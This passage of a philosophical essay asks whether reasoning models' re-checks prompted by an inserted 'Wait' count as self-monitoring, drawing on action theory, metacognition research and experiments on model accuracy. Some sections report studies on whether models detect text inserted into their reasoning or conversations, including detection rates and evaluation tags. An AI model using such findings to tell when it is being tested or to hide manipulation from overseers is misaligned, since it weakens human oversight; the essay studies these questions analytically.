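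Nor did shifts consistently follow uncertainty. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, calculated from the probability p of each possible next token:

H = −Σ p × log p

An increase of one standard deviation in average entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift in crosswords but cut them by about 40 per cent in mathematics. This is evidence against the responsive version for these models, at least if entropy is the relevant sign of trouble.

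### The triggered second pass

For the triggered version, the researchers queried the model again under the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They did this whether the first answer was right or wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. Of the 320,000 answer pairs, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

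More than twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If the second pass were just another draw from the same model, the two counts should be about equal, since neither attempt would have an advantage over the other. The cue therefore did more than prompt another draw.

It is less clear that the model could tell which answers needed changing. About 103,000 first answers were right and 217,000 were wrong, so the second pass corrected 23 per cent of the wrong answers and made 23 per cent of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because about twice as many first answers were wrong as right. The same calculation gives mixed results for the other models and for crosswords.

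| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |

The 7B Qwen model shows some sign of selectivity, but the same cue made Llama worse. The crossword results look much like those from sampling a new answer, with 5,380 repairs and 5,004 losses.

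Equal rates of repair and spoiling give little support for selectivity, but they do not rule it out. The counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so Qwen2.5-1.5B may have changed far more than 23 per cent of its wrong answers. Even that would not prove selectivity, since wrong answers tend to change more often than right ones on any second attempt.

The gain in mathematics may not come from re-checking. The cue also tells the model to think step by step, which can improve reasoning by itself, and the experiment has no second pass with a neutral cue to compare against. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also leave it unclear whether the second query contains the first attempt. If it does not, the model had nothing to re-check and was answering afresh with an extra instruction.

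They report that the cue helps most when the model is uncertain. In a larger set of mathematics attempts, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the fifth of cases with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points for the rest. Most of this difference arises because more answers were wrong to begin with in the high-entropy group (80 per cent, compared with 64 per cent in the other). If the cue repaired 23 per cent of wrong answers and spoiled 23 per cent of right ones in both groups, the gains would be about 14 and 7 points. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding where to insert a cue, though whether a program that does so is part of the system depends on where the system's boundaries are drawn.

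### How far the comparison goes

These experiments provide little evidence about models that re-check often. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost never introduces "wait" in Qwen2.5's model family, so few shifts are likely. The mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, whereas the reasoning models in the NoWait experiments wrote 12,000 to 16,000 on AIME problems.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did test DeepSeek-R1, but they report two different shift rates for it on MATH-500. One is at most 0.25 per cent, and the other is about 5 per cent. R1 also solved only about half the problems in their test, while the much smaller s1 solves 93 per cent. Something about the set-up, perhaps the token limit, seems to have prevented R1 from reasoning normally.

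The spontaneous shifts were also partly prompted. The crossword prompt instructed the model in advance to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if any of its checks failed, and the mathematics prompt instructed it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error. The shifts still count as spontaneous because the model had to decide when those conditions held.

Even taken at face value, the results do not support the debunking form of the argument. Premise 4 holds that spontaneous and triggered re-checks correct the same kinds of mistake, but triggered re-checks raised the Qwen models' accuracy in mathematics, while spontaneous ones were associated with lower accuracy. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers applied the cue to every answer, while spontaneous shifts occurred mostly in traces that were already failing. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to find the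 points where a model writes "wait" by itself, suppress the word there in some runs and leave it in others, and insert it at matched points where the model would have carried on.

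## Whether starting a check matters or only guiding it

Premise 1 of the argument against the self-monitoring reading requires a system to start its own checks. Philosophers of action have debated a similar requirement for bodily movement. Some hold that a movement counts as a person's action because of how it began, and others that it counts because the person controls it while it is under way. The person who starts a movement usually also controls it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now think intentions help both to start and to guide actions. In a prompted re-check, however, a user or a program starts the check, and the model may guide it.

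### Guidance while a movement happens

In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's own desires and beliefs cause it. In a well-known counterexample, a climber is tired of holding his friend on a rope and decides to let go. The decision horrifies him so much that he trembles, and the rope slips. His intention caused the friend's fall, but he did not let go intentionally.

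Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) argues instead that movements are actions if the person guides them as they occur, and that whether she does so "is not a matter of their antecedents" (quoted in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). On this view, the opening of the climber's hands is not an action, because he has no control over them as they open. Frankfurt counts behaviour as guided if it is ready to adjust to compensate for anything that would throw it off course, and if whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. For example, when a gust pushes a walker sideways and she leans into it, the wind explains the stumble, but her sense of balance explains the lean.

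For Frankfurt, the guidance must also be the agent's own. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, stresses this requirement, which separates a person's actions from local processes in her body, such as her pupils widening in dim light. Frankfurt did not think that meeting it requires deliberation. According to the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, he thought the same contrast between acting and being moved applies to spiders.

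His best-known example is a driver coasting downhill. She is happy with the car's speed and direction, so she never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Gravity alone moves the car, but she is still guiding it because she is ready and able to intervene. She would be guiding it even if a passenger had released the handbrake.

Many re-checks resemble this drive, since reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer when they reflect on it. On Frankfurt's account, a re-check that changes nothing can still be guided if an error would have changed its course. Zhou, Rong and Lin's experiment comes close to testing this, since their model nearly always recovered from an inserted false admission of error. The insertion explains the disturbance but doesn't explain the recovery, so both parts of the definition seem to hold for that model.

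A defender of Davidson can accept part of Frankfurt's point. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, suggests requiring that the belief and desire keep causing the movement for as long as it lasts. On that revision, what happens after the movement starts also matters.

Breathing is a harder case for Frankfurt. *Agentially Controlled Action* describes how sensors in the brainstem and arteries track the gases in the blood, and how the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of each breath. A person can take over whenever she likes. If being able to intervene were enough for guidance, every breath she took without noticing would be her action. The paper concludes that an agent controls a movement only by actually intervening in it, often through many small adjustments.

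This is a strong objection to treating readiness alone as action, but a weaker one to treating guidance as a mark of monitoring. The brainstem does pick up information about how breathing is going and uses it to change what happens next. The person is not involved, and the disagreement is over whether the regulation is hers.

### What triggers a response and what built it

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which the word "start" tends to conflate. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause explains why the thermostat is connected to the garage door and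 not to the furnace, which might be that the friend wired it up to let the dog out in warm weather. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse, whose movement triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske defines behaviour as a process in which an internal state causes a movement. When an experimenter switches on a light and a trained rat presses a lever, the response is the rat's own, even though the experimenter triggered it. If she instead pressed the lever with the rat's paw, the rat would not have done anything, because its internal state would not have caused the movement.

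An inserted "Wait" is more like a light that cues an animal to move its paw than a hand that moves the paw for it. The program does write that one word for the model, as an experimenter might move the paw, but the model generates everything after it.

The rat's training also suggests what to look for in a model. Some state in the rat's brain reliably accompanies the light, which Dretske calls "indicating" it. Pressing the lever brings food only when the light is on, so that state gradually comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the light. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

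Reinforcement learning works in a roughly similar way. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, it made "wait" a better sign of a planted error, perhaps by strengthening a link between the word and some internal sign of error. But most models first learned the word by copying traces, and a model could copy expressions of doubt without linking them to any sign of a mistake. For a triggered re-check, Dretske's approach gives much more weight to what training built the model to do after "Wait" than to who supplied the word.

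Ludwig (1993) raises several objections in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. We could explain a person's behaviour by her reasons even if we were convinced she had come into existence five minutes ago, with no history of learning. A belief also has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may do nothing, return the insult, or plan your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants.

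His most damaging objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its function only when it already causes the movement, so having the function cannot explain why it causes the movement. The earlier correlation explains that, and the representation seems to add nothing to the explanation.

If Ludwig is right, Dretske has not shown how the meaning of a mental state explains behaviour. But the distinction between triggering and structuring causes still holds, and the case against requiring self-initiation every time needs only that distinction. The example of the five-minute-old person does, however, give a reason not to make training history a condition of self-monitoring. A model whose identical weights came about by accident would re-check in exactly the same way, so it is better to ask what a model's internal states respond to now.

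Dretske's distinction also doesn't guarantee that anything guides a response after it is triggered. A trained reflex has a structuring cause, but it may still run to completion regardless of the result.

### Strawson's mental ballistics

Aguilar notes an exception to Frankfurt's account in ballistic actions, which happen too fast for the agent to affect them once they have begun. In *Mental ballistics*, Strawson (2003) takes nearly all thinking to be ballistic in a related sense, because it runs by itself once the thinker has set it going.

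Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, gives the example of dividing 1216 by 8. You set your mind to the problem, and the thought comes to divide 12 by 8, then 1 with a remainder of 4, and eventually 152. Strawson writes that action's role in thought is "entirely prefatory". For him, setting your mind to the problem can be an action, as can bringing a wandering mind back or stopping, but the arrival of 152 is no more an action than falling is after you have jumped off a wall.

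If this is right, there is good reason to require that self-monitoring be self-initiated. Almost all a thinker contributes would be starting the thinking, and a program that appends "Wait" would do that instead. The requirement still would not help to separate triggered re-checks from spontaneous ones. When a model generates "Wait" itself, the word comes from the same process as every other token, so it seems to be another thought that simply arrives rather than an act of starting a check.

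Wu points out in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* that Strawson faces the same problem with people. Strawson says that setting one's mind to a problem may involve picturing key words or rehearsing steps of an inference. But he has just classed imagining and reasoning as automatic, so by his own standard, setting one's mind to a problem is no more an action than the thinking that follows.

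Wu shows how far the trouble spreads. When someone reaches for a glass, the path of her arm, its speed and the force of her grip are all automatic too. Three claims together would abolish action altogether:

- Automatic processes pervade human activity.
- An action requires the agent's control.
- Whatever is automatic is not under control.

Wu treats this result as absurd and looks for an account on which an action can be partly automatic. A pianist, for example, practises a difficult left-hand passage until it becomes automatic so that she can play the whole piece as she intends. Seli likewise observes that even raising an arm depends on nerve and muscle processes that run automatically once begun, so if actions required direct control, almost nothing people do would count as an action.

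Wu's own account starts with the problem of selection. A mathematics student trying to recall an axiom in an exam has a huge number of propositions in memory, and to act she has to select the relevant one. Re-checking poses a comparable problem because any step in a trace might be the wrong one, and "Wait" does nothing to indicate which.

In *Meditation and the scope of mental action*, Upton and Brent (2018) argue that Strawson also overlooks what people do after thinking has begun. Someone meditating fixes her attention on her breath, notices that her thoughts have drifted, and brings them back. She brings them back because she has noticed the drift, whether she sat down by herself or a teacher told her to begin. This holds even if, as Strawson could say, each return is another act of setting the mind going.

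Strawson's conclusion also does not entail premise 1. His thesis is about which mental events are actions, and monitoring need not be an action. For example, someone adding up figures can have the unbidden thought that the total looks too small, and that thought is still information about how her sum is going.

### Metacognition as control of mental acts

In *A plea for mental acts*, Joëlle Proust defines mental action as the capacity to reach desired mental states by appropriately monitoring one's own mental processes. On such a view, according to an interview in 3:16 AM, metacognition covers predicting whether one can perform a mental action, deciding how to do it, determining whether and when it has succeeded, and evaluating the outcome.

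A person still has to do most of the guiding when someone else sets the task. A person asked for the capital of Australia may sense that she knows it, think of Sydney, reject it, and settle on Canberra. She controlled the search even though someone else chose the question. Arango-Muñoz and Bermúdez argue similarly that remembering in general needs some control over what it produces, because it reconstructs the past imperfectly, and they identify that control with metacognition.

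Proust (2007), in *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, also distinguishes metacognition from merely representing someone's thoughts. One difference is causal contiguity, roughly a direct causal link between the evaluation and the process it evaluates. A teacher who suspects a mistake in a pupil's sum has no such link to the pupil's thinking. A model that only reread its trace might be in the teacher's position, even if it had started the re-check itself. Whether a re-check counts as self-monitoring may therefore depend more on this link than on who started it.

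The main difficulty for Proust is whether people can guide their thoughts the way they guide their limbs. According to a review of *Mental Actions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, bodily action has a gap between setting a definite aim and carrying it out, but mental action seems to leave no room for one. Someone who specifies exactly which thought they intend to have is already having it. Proust recognises a version of this problem, which she calls the access puzzle.

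The objection is somewhat persuasive for picturing a childhood bedroom, but much less so for checking. Seli points out that someone working out 288 divided by 12 knows what kind of answer she wants without knowing that it is 24. If she knew, she would have no reason to calculate. Similarly, she can set out to check a total without knowing whether it is right. A check also takes several steps, so she can change direction if something looks wrong.

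### Three prompted re-checks

These accounts give different weight to three ways of prompting a model.

In the first case, the user provides the trigger and the aim by asking the model to double-check its answer, and the model chooses what to examine and when to stop. If the model then examines a doubtful step, corrects any error there and stops once the matter is settled, it is guiding the check in Frankfurt's sense and exercising most of the control that Proust describes.

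A model that gives up its answer simply because the user sounds doubtful is letting the user guide the check. Whether a given model guides its own check once prompted has to be tested. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told models to reconsider their mathematics answers, the results for Qwen2.5-7B were at least compatible with some guidance by the model, whereas Llama 3.1-8B changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones.

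In the second case, software appends "Wait" once, as in the raspberry example. The re-check runs from "Wait" to the next end-of-thinking marker, which the software accepts. During the re-check, the model can choose a step, keep or change its answer, and finish as freely as in the first case. It could write that the count was right and end the trace immediately.

In the third case, the software suppresses the marker repeatedly, discarding markers that would have ended the re-check as well as the one that would have ended the original reasoning. Frankfurt's driver had to be in a position to intervene, and the model is only partly in that position. It can still affect what it writes next, but it cannot stop until the program reaches its set number of insertions.

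| | User asks for a double-check | "Wait" appended once | Marker suppressed repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the start | User | Program | Program, every time |
| Source of the choice of steps | Model | Model | Model, within each stretch |
| Source of the end | Model | Model | Program, until its last insertion |
| Starting requirement | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Regulation requirement | May pass | May pass | Fails |

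Repeated suppression fails the regulation requirement because ending a check is part of regulating it. Nelson and Narens count ending an action as control, and even Barandiaran and colleagues' undemanding idea of interactional asymmetry can rest solely on the ability to halt an interaction. If a check continues regardless of its results, those results do not control it. One might expect such a process to produce the loops and falling accuracy that researchers observed under repeated forcing.

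The model could still be monitoring its work under these conditions, just as a student who has to stay in the exam hall after finishing may know that her answers are right. If a model tried to end its trace sooner after right answers than after equally long wrong ones on the same problems, the end markers that the software discarded would be evidence of monitoring that the model was prevented from using.

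### Which version survives

The claim that self-monitoring requires a system to start every check itself is mistaken. Frankfurt and Dretske both explain how an activity can belong to an agent when something else triggered it, and Strawson's reason for giving priority to the start would also rule out the start as the agent's own.

The capacity version has a different weakness. Being able to take a deliberate breath does not make an unnoticed breath an action. Similarly, being able to start some of its re-checks does not make a model's triggered re-check self-monitoring. Whether a triggered re-check is self-monitoring depends on what happens during it, and if the model guides it, it is hard to see what the unused ability to start others would add.

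The responsive version requires a system to monitor its work between checks and start a check when it detects a sign of trouble. This ability is worth having, but it is more demanding than monitoring during a check, and a system could do the latter without it. The responsive version is a reasonable condition on unprompted vigilance but too strict for self-monitoring in general.

The regulation version is defensible with two amendments. First, the ability to steer a check is not enough if the steering never depends on how the check is going. The course of the check, including when it ends, has to respond to information the system picks up about its own work. A re-check that confirms a right answer can meet this standard, as long as an error would have changed its course. Second, the version should be a condition only on self-regulated checking. A system can monitor without controlling anything,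 so one that fails the condition may still be monitoring.

If premise 1 uses this version, the direct argument shows that a trace prolonged by repeated suppression is not a self-regulated check. It shows the same about a re-check that follows a user's request or a single "Wait" only if the argument's defender can also show that the model did not steer the re-check.

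## Whose initiative it is

Premise 2 of the argument is that something outside the model starts a triggered re-check, which seems clear when a program adds "Wait" to a trace. But the surrounding software picks every token, including a "Wait" that the model generates spontaneously, so it is unclear why only the spontaneous re-check would count as started by the model.

### The same text gives the same probabilities

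Suppose a model has written some reasoning, x, and now gives "Wait" a probability of 30 per cent. In one run, the software happens to draw "Wait". In another, it draws "So", and a program replaces that with "Wait". The model then receives the same string in both runs. For any continuation y₁ … yₙ, it computes

P(y₁ … yₙ | x, "Wait") = ∏ P(yᵢ | x, "Wait", y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The right-hand side does not depend on how "Wait" got there, so the chances that the model finds a mistake, keeps its answer or stops are the same in both runs. The identity argument is that if the first re-check counts as self-monitoring because of what happens after "Wait", so does the second.

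The model also processed x in the same way in both runs before "Wait" appeared, including any sign of trouble that made the word 30 per cent likely. The runs differ only in whether the software drew the word or substituted it.

The difference between the model and the program appears only over many cases. The model might give "Wait" a probability of 30 per cent after x and 1 per cent after reasoning that is going well, whereas the program inserts it after both. Spontaneous re-checks therefore cluster where the model's internal state makes the word likely. In OLMo-3 they clustered around mistakes, since it wrote "wait" nearly three times as often after a planted error as after a correct step. The start of a re-check is the model's own in the sense that it depends on the model's state. If the reasoning had seemed sound, "Wait" would probably not have appeared.

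The identity argument depends on the tokens matching exactly. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on whether models can examine their own states, points out that the same word can in principle be split into tokens in more than one way, so pasted text may differ slightly from text the model would have produced. Rounding also makes the probabilities vary slightly from run to run, but this happens whoever supplied the word. Because computers round numbers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests a server processes together can change the order of such sums.

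### Whether models can tell inserted text from their own

If the identity argument is right, a model can detect that a word was unlikely but not that someone inserted it. An unlikely word that the software drew by chance would leave exactly the same evidence. The model can still make an informed guess:

odds of insertion = odds before × q/p

Suppose a program intervenes in one trace in a hundred and always inserts "Wait". When "Wait" appears where the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent, the chance that the program inserted it is about 2 per cent, but if the model had given it 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 91 per cent. An insertion is therefore hardest to detect where the model was likely to re-check anyway.

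Experiments suggest that some models can make this kind of comparison. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model typically called it an accident. In a second condition, he added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's state before the forced reply. The models then called the word an accident less often, and Claude Opus 4.1 made up a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

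The models therefore seem to consult a record of what they were about to say. Lindsey reasons that to disown a word, a model must estimate how likely it was to produce that word. When he altered the record, the model accepted a word it had not chosen.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They asked it to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and told it to report afterwards whether someone else had written the opening. Across five subject areas, the model assigned a probability of 56 to 99 per cent to the answer that someone else had written it. They then replaced the model's stored computations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis, or the equivalent in the other areas. The probability fell to 16 per cent in one area and below 1 per cent in the rest.

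The swap worked even when made after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore compared the opening with its earlier intention when it had to give a verdict, not while it was writing. Budget forcing never requires a verdict, so a model that could make the comparison might not do so.

Newer models are better at detecting inserted text, but they rely partly on superficial cues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model did not prefer. When asked whether any earlier text was not its own, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged text it had written. With stronger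 prompting, it caught 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

Anthropic's models detected more insertions when another model had reworded them, which suggests that style was an important cue. In a separate programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the evaluation software had left in another model's messages. The identity argument does not apply to such cases, because the tags make the text different. When Wang and colleagues replaced part of a conversation and asked models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement without being asked.

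Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to an inserted "Wait" in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, where they edited the traces of four large open reasoning models. In one condition, they gave each model the first half of its own trace, edited in half of the cases, and told it to finish the reasoning and note any change. The models rarely did significantly better than guessing. When they weren't warned that edits were possible, they performed at chance even on completed traces. They were also no better at spotting edits to their own traces than to those of other models, so the few edits they did detect were probably noticed through a general ability to spot odd reasoning.

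Models were much better at locating edits that looked out of place. When Napa and colleagues told models that a trace contained an added step that was irrelevant to the problem, the models located it between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time. They almost never located a step that the researchers had deleted or paraphrased. None of these experiments inserted a single "Wait", which is probably harder to detect than most of the edits tested because the word is common in reasoning traces and rarely looks out of place there.

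An undetected insertion can still affect what follows. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured a word's surprise, S = −log p, and the entropy H of the model's probabilities before the word. For words that software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, S equals H on average. They found that the relative change in entropy after a word follows roughly

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data, and a is positive. A "Wait" to which the model gave a probability of 1 per cent has a surprise of 4.6, measured with natural logarithms. If H was 1, that is far more surprising than an average word, so the model's next prediction would tend to be less certain. This could help explain why forced re-checks reopen settled answers. But a "Wait" that was equally unlikely and that the software drew by chance would have the same effect, as the identity argument implies.

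A re-check prompted by inserted text is not self-initiated just because the model fails to notice the insertion. Similarly, a hypnotised person may sincerely believe that opening the window was her idea, even though the hypnotist suggested it.

### Four ways to start a re-check

The sign of trouble and the response to it can come from different places, as a comparison of four systems shows.

| System | Source of the sign of trouble | Source of the response | Does the start depend on whether something is wrong? |
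|---|---|---|---|
| Model samples "Wait" | Model's internal state | Model's probabilities | Yes, if the state tracks errors |
| Software inserts "Wait" at random | None | Software | No |
| Software inserts "Wait" when entropy is high | Model's entropy | Software | Yes, if entropy tracks errors |
| Model writes itself an instruction to re-check | None, unless the instruction specifies one | Model, following its own earlier text | Only if the instruction does |

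A process that inserts "Wait" at random can produce exactly the same trace as a model that samples the word itself. Telling them apart requires looking at where the word appears across many traces.

A model's entropy can be a sign of possible trouble, but it triggers these re-checks only because separate software monitors it and acts on it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro selected the most uncertain fifth of first answers. A model working on one problem cannot determine whether its answer falls in that fifth, because that depends on the other answers in the set. People and software therefore supplied both the standard for what counts as trouble and the response to it. A product could use a fixed threshold instead, but someone would still have to choose it.

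A model might also begin a trace by writing that it will check every result before moving on. Its later re-checks then follow from its own text, much as a person takes her medicine because she set an alarm that morning. They are the model's own on the every-time version of the self-initiation condition, but they follow a blanket policy. An instruction to go back whenever a total looks too small would not be a blanket policy, provided that the model can recognize such totals. The identity argument applies here too, because the model would follow the same sentence with the same probabilities if a program had inserted it into the trace.

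Software can also share the response with the model. Suppose it multiplies the odds of "Wait" by a factor k before drawing a token:

new odds of "Wait" = k × p/(1 − p)

When k is 1, this is ordinary sampling. A very large k effectively inserts the word, and a k near zero suppresses it, as NoWait does. When k is 20, a probability of 1 per cent becomes about 17 per cent, and 30 per cent becomes about 90 per cent. "Wait" is then much more common everywhere, but the model's state still strongly affects where it appears. That effect disappears as k increases further. Whether the model or the software has the initiative is therefore a matter of degree.

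### Counting the software as part of the system

If a company sells the model and the entropy-monitoring software as one product, whether the product starts its own re-checks depends on what counts as the system. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post about the philosopher David Chalmers, lists four candidates for what people talk to when they use a chatbot: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, and a thread. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation over the abstract model and the hardware.

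A thread is a better candidate than an abstract model for what starts a check, because a set of weights does nothing until software runs it. But every thread also needs software to choose its tokens, so someone who accepts Chalmers's view must still decide whether a program that inserts "Wait" is part of the thread or interferes with it.

If the program is part of the system, premise 2 is false of that system. In the raspberry example, s1 and the script together restarted their own reasoning, which satisfies the every-time version but not the responsive version, because the script follows a blanket policy. A model combined with software that monitors its entropy could satisfy both versions, since the combined system detects a sign of its own uncertainty and starts a check in response.

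This move risks making self-monitoring too easy. A pupil and her teacher, or any worker and supervisor, could together count as a system that checks its own work. One safeguard is to decide what belongs to the system before asking who does the checking. A company's audit department is part of the company because the company employs and directs it, but a tax inspector who reads the company's accounts is not. Similarly, a program that runs on every question as part of a product belongs to the product, but a user who happens to ask "are you sure?" does not. If the program belongs to the product, its faults do too, including any right answers spoiled by its repeated insertions.

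The other safeguard is not to credit a part with what the whole does. A company that audits itself may have a sales department that never checks its own figures, and a product might likewise monitor itself although the model inside it does not. The self-monitoring reading is a claim about the model, so self-monitoring by the larger system does not support it. For the model, premise 2 remains true whenever a program inserts the word regardless of the model's state.

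### The training objection

A defender of the argument might reply that even spontaneous re-checks come from outside, because developers trained the model to make them. Training also affects how models respond to their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read answers to the same questions, and each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. They then looked for this effect in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 at successive stages of training. The pretrained model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text. Training on example responses produced a difference, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferred responses extended the difference to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

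The usual reply is that upbringing and schooling do the same for people. A pupil may check her sums only because a teacher drilled her to, but when she goes back over one at home, she is the one checking. In Dretske's terms, the drilling is a structuring cause of her check, not a triggering cause. The objection is also too broad. If training made every re-check external, it would also make every answer and mistake external, and the self-initiation condition could no longer separate spontaneous re-checks from triggered ones.

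The comparison with schooling is weaker in some respects. Schools teach children who already keep track of their own thinking to some extent, as the toddlers who asked for help did. Training has to build much more of this ability in a model, though not from nothing. Even the pretrained Llama model became more certain as unsurprising words accumulated in its text, and Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that later training may amplify this tendency.

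A pupil also practises on her own mistakes. OLMo-3 first began to treat its own text differently after training on example responses, which involved no such practice. Reinforcement learning is closer to schooling because the model learns from its own attempts. Even so, *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* doubts that rewarding good lines of reasoning would produce introspection. A model can judge that a line of its own text is misguided by reading it, just as it judges a user's text, so it could become a good checker without any special access to its own processing.

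An adult can decide that a habit of checking is pointless and give it up, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can drop the habit only while something in the current text leads it to.

These differences are good reasons not to credit a model with choosing to be careful in the way a person can, but they do not rule out that its re-checks are self-monitoring. A woman who checks the stove out of a habit she cannot break still finds out whether she left it on.

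### Who sets thinking effort in deployed models

Companies that sell access to reasoning models also let others influence how much a model checks, usually without adding words to its trace. Anthropic's 2026 documentation describes how the company divides this control.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether to think about each request and for how long. Developers can steer this with an effort level, standing instructions, or guidance in individual messages. In Claude Fable 5.2, this adaptive thinking is always on. Anthropic says the model determines when and how much to think, while the effort setting controls how deeply. Developers can set the effort for each request; otherwise, Anthropic applies the model's default level.

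The effort setting affects more than the length of a trace. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a guide for users of its programming tool, explains that the setting also affects how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses, and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. A product may also use routing software to send each request to one of several models, which would settle part of the question before the chosen model runs.

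| Who or what | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Company that makes the model | Training and the default effort level |
| Developer | Effort for each request, and standing instructions |
| User | Wording of the request, and the effort level where the product offers one |
| Routing software, if there is any | Which model receives the request |
| Model | Whether to think, for how long, and where to re-check, within those settings |

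By raising the effort level, a developer can make re-checks more common while the model's state determines where they occur. An inserted "Wait", by contrast, starts a particular re-check. Raising the effort level is like a manager telling an accountant to be more thorough. The accountant still decides which figures to go over, and she can do so because something looks wrong.

A high setting could also make a model re-check everything, and the model would then be following the developer's blanket policy. Anthropic describes the model as deciding for itself, which explains how the controls work but is not evidence that the model thinks longer when its reasoning is going wrong. To test this, researchers could plant errors in some traces, leave others correct, and run both at low and high effort. If higher effort added as many re-checks after correct steps as after errors, the extra ones would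 reflect only the developer's setting. If it added them mainly after errors, the setting would be making the model more responsive to its own signs that something is wrong.

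## People who check only when prompted

Psychologists often study people who do something well when told to but rarely think to do it themselves. When such a person checks her own work because someone prompted her, psychologists still count this as self-monitoring. But if she goes on needing prompts, they treat that as a deficit in self-regulation.

### Children who rehearse when told to

In 1966 Flavell, Beach and Chinsky showed children a row of pictures, pointed to several of them in order, and asked the children to point to the same ones, sometimes after a 15-second wait. Repeating the names is a good way to remember the pictures, but the researchers deliberately did not suggest it. During the wait, the visor of a toy space helmet covered the child's eyes while a researcher trained in lip-reading watched the child's mouth. The five-year-olds almost never said the names, while older children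 did so more often.

Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) then tested whether children who didn't rehearse could. In a sample of 89 children, they identified some who rarely rehearsed and told them to whisper the names. These children's recall rose to about the level of those who rehearsed unprompted. When the researchers let them choose whether to rehearse, more than half stopped.

Flavell called this pattern a production deficiency. Brown and Campione (1977), in *Memory Strategies in Learning*, explain that a child with a production deficiency can use a strategy when instructed but does not use it spontaneously. A child with a mediation deficiency uses the strategy but doesn't benefit from it. A language model that corrects a planted error only after someone adds "Wait" seems to have a production deficiency. Llama 3.1-8B became less accurate in mathematics when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro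 told it to reconsider, which looks more like a mediation deficiency.

Rehearsal is a form of control, though, and a child can repeat names without knowing how well she has learned them. Brown and Campione report that children in the early school years typically expect to recall every item on a list that is too long for them. A child who thinks she will remember everything has no reason to rehearse, so the instruction to rehearse may substitute for monitoring that she isn't doing. The experiment by Keeney and colleagues therefore shows that children can have an ability they don't use, but not that they were monitoring their memory once they began to rehearse.

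Young children also depend on instructions less than these early studies suggested. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated the 1966 experiment in 17 laboratories. Older children again rehearsed more. But according to Boys Town, whose research hospital took part, 75 per cent of the five-year-olds said the names at least some of the time, compared with 10 per cent in 1966. A child with a production deficiency may still start a strategy herself on some trials and need a prompt on others.

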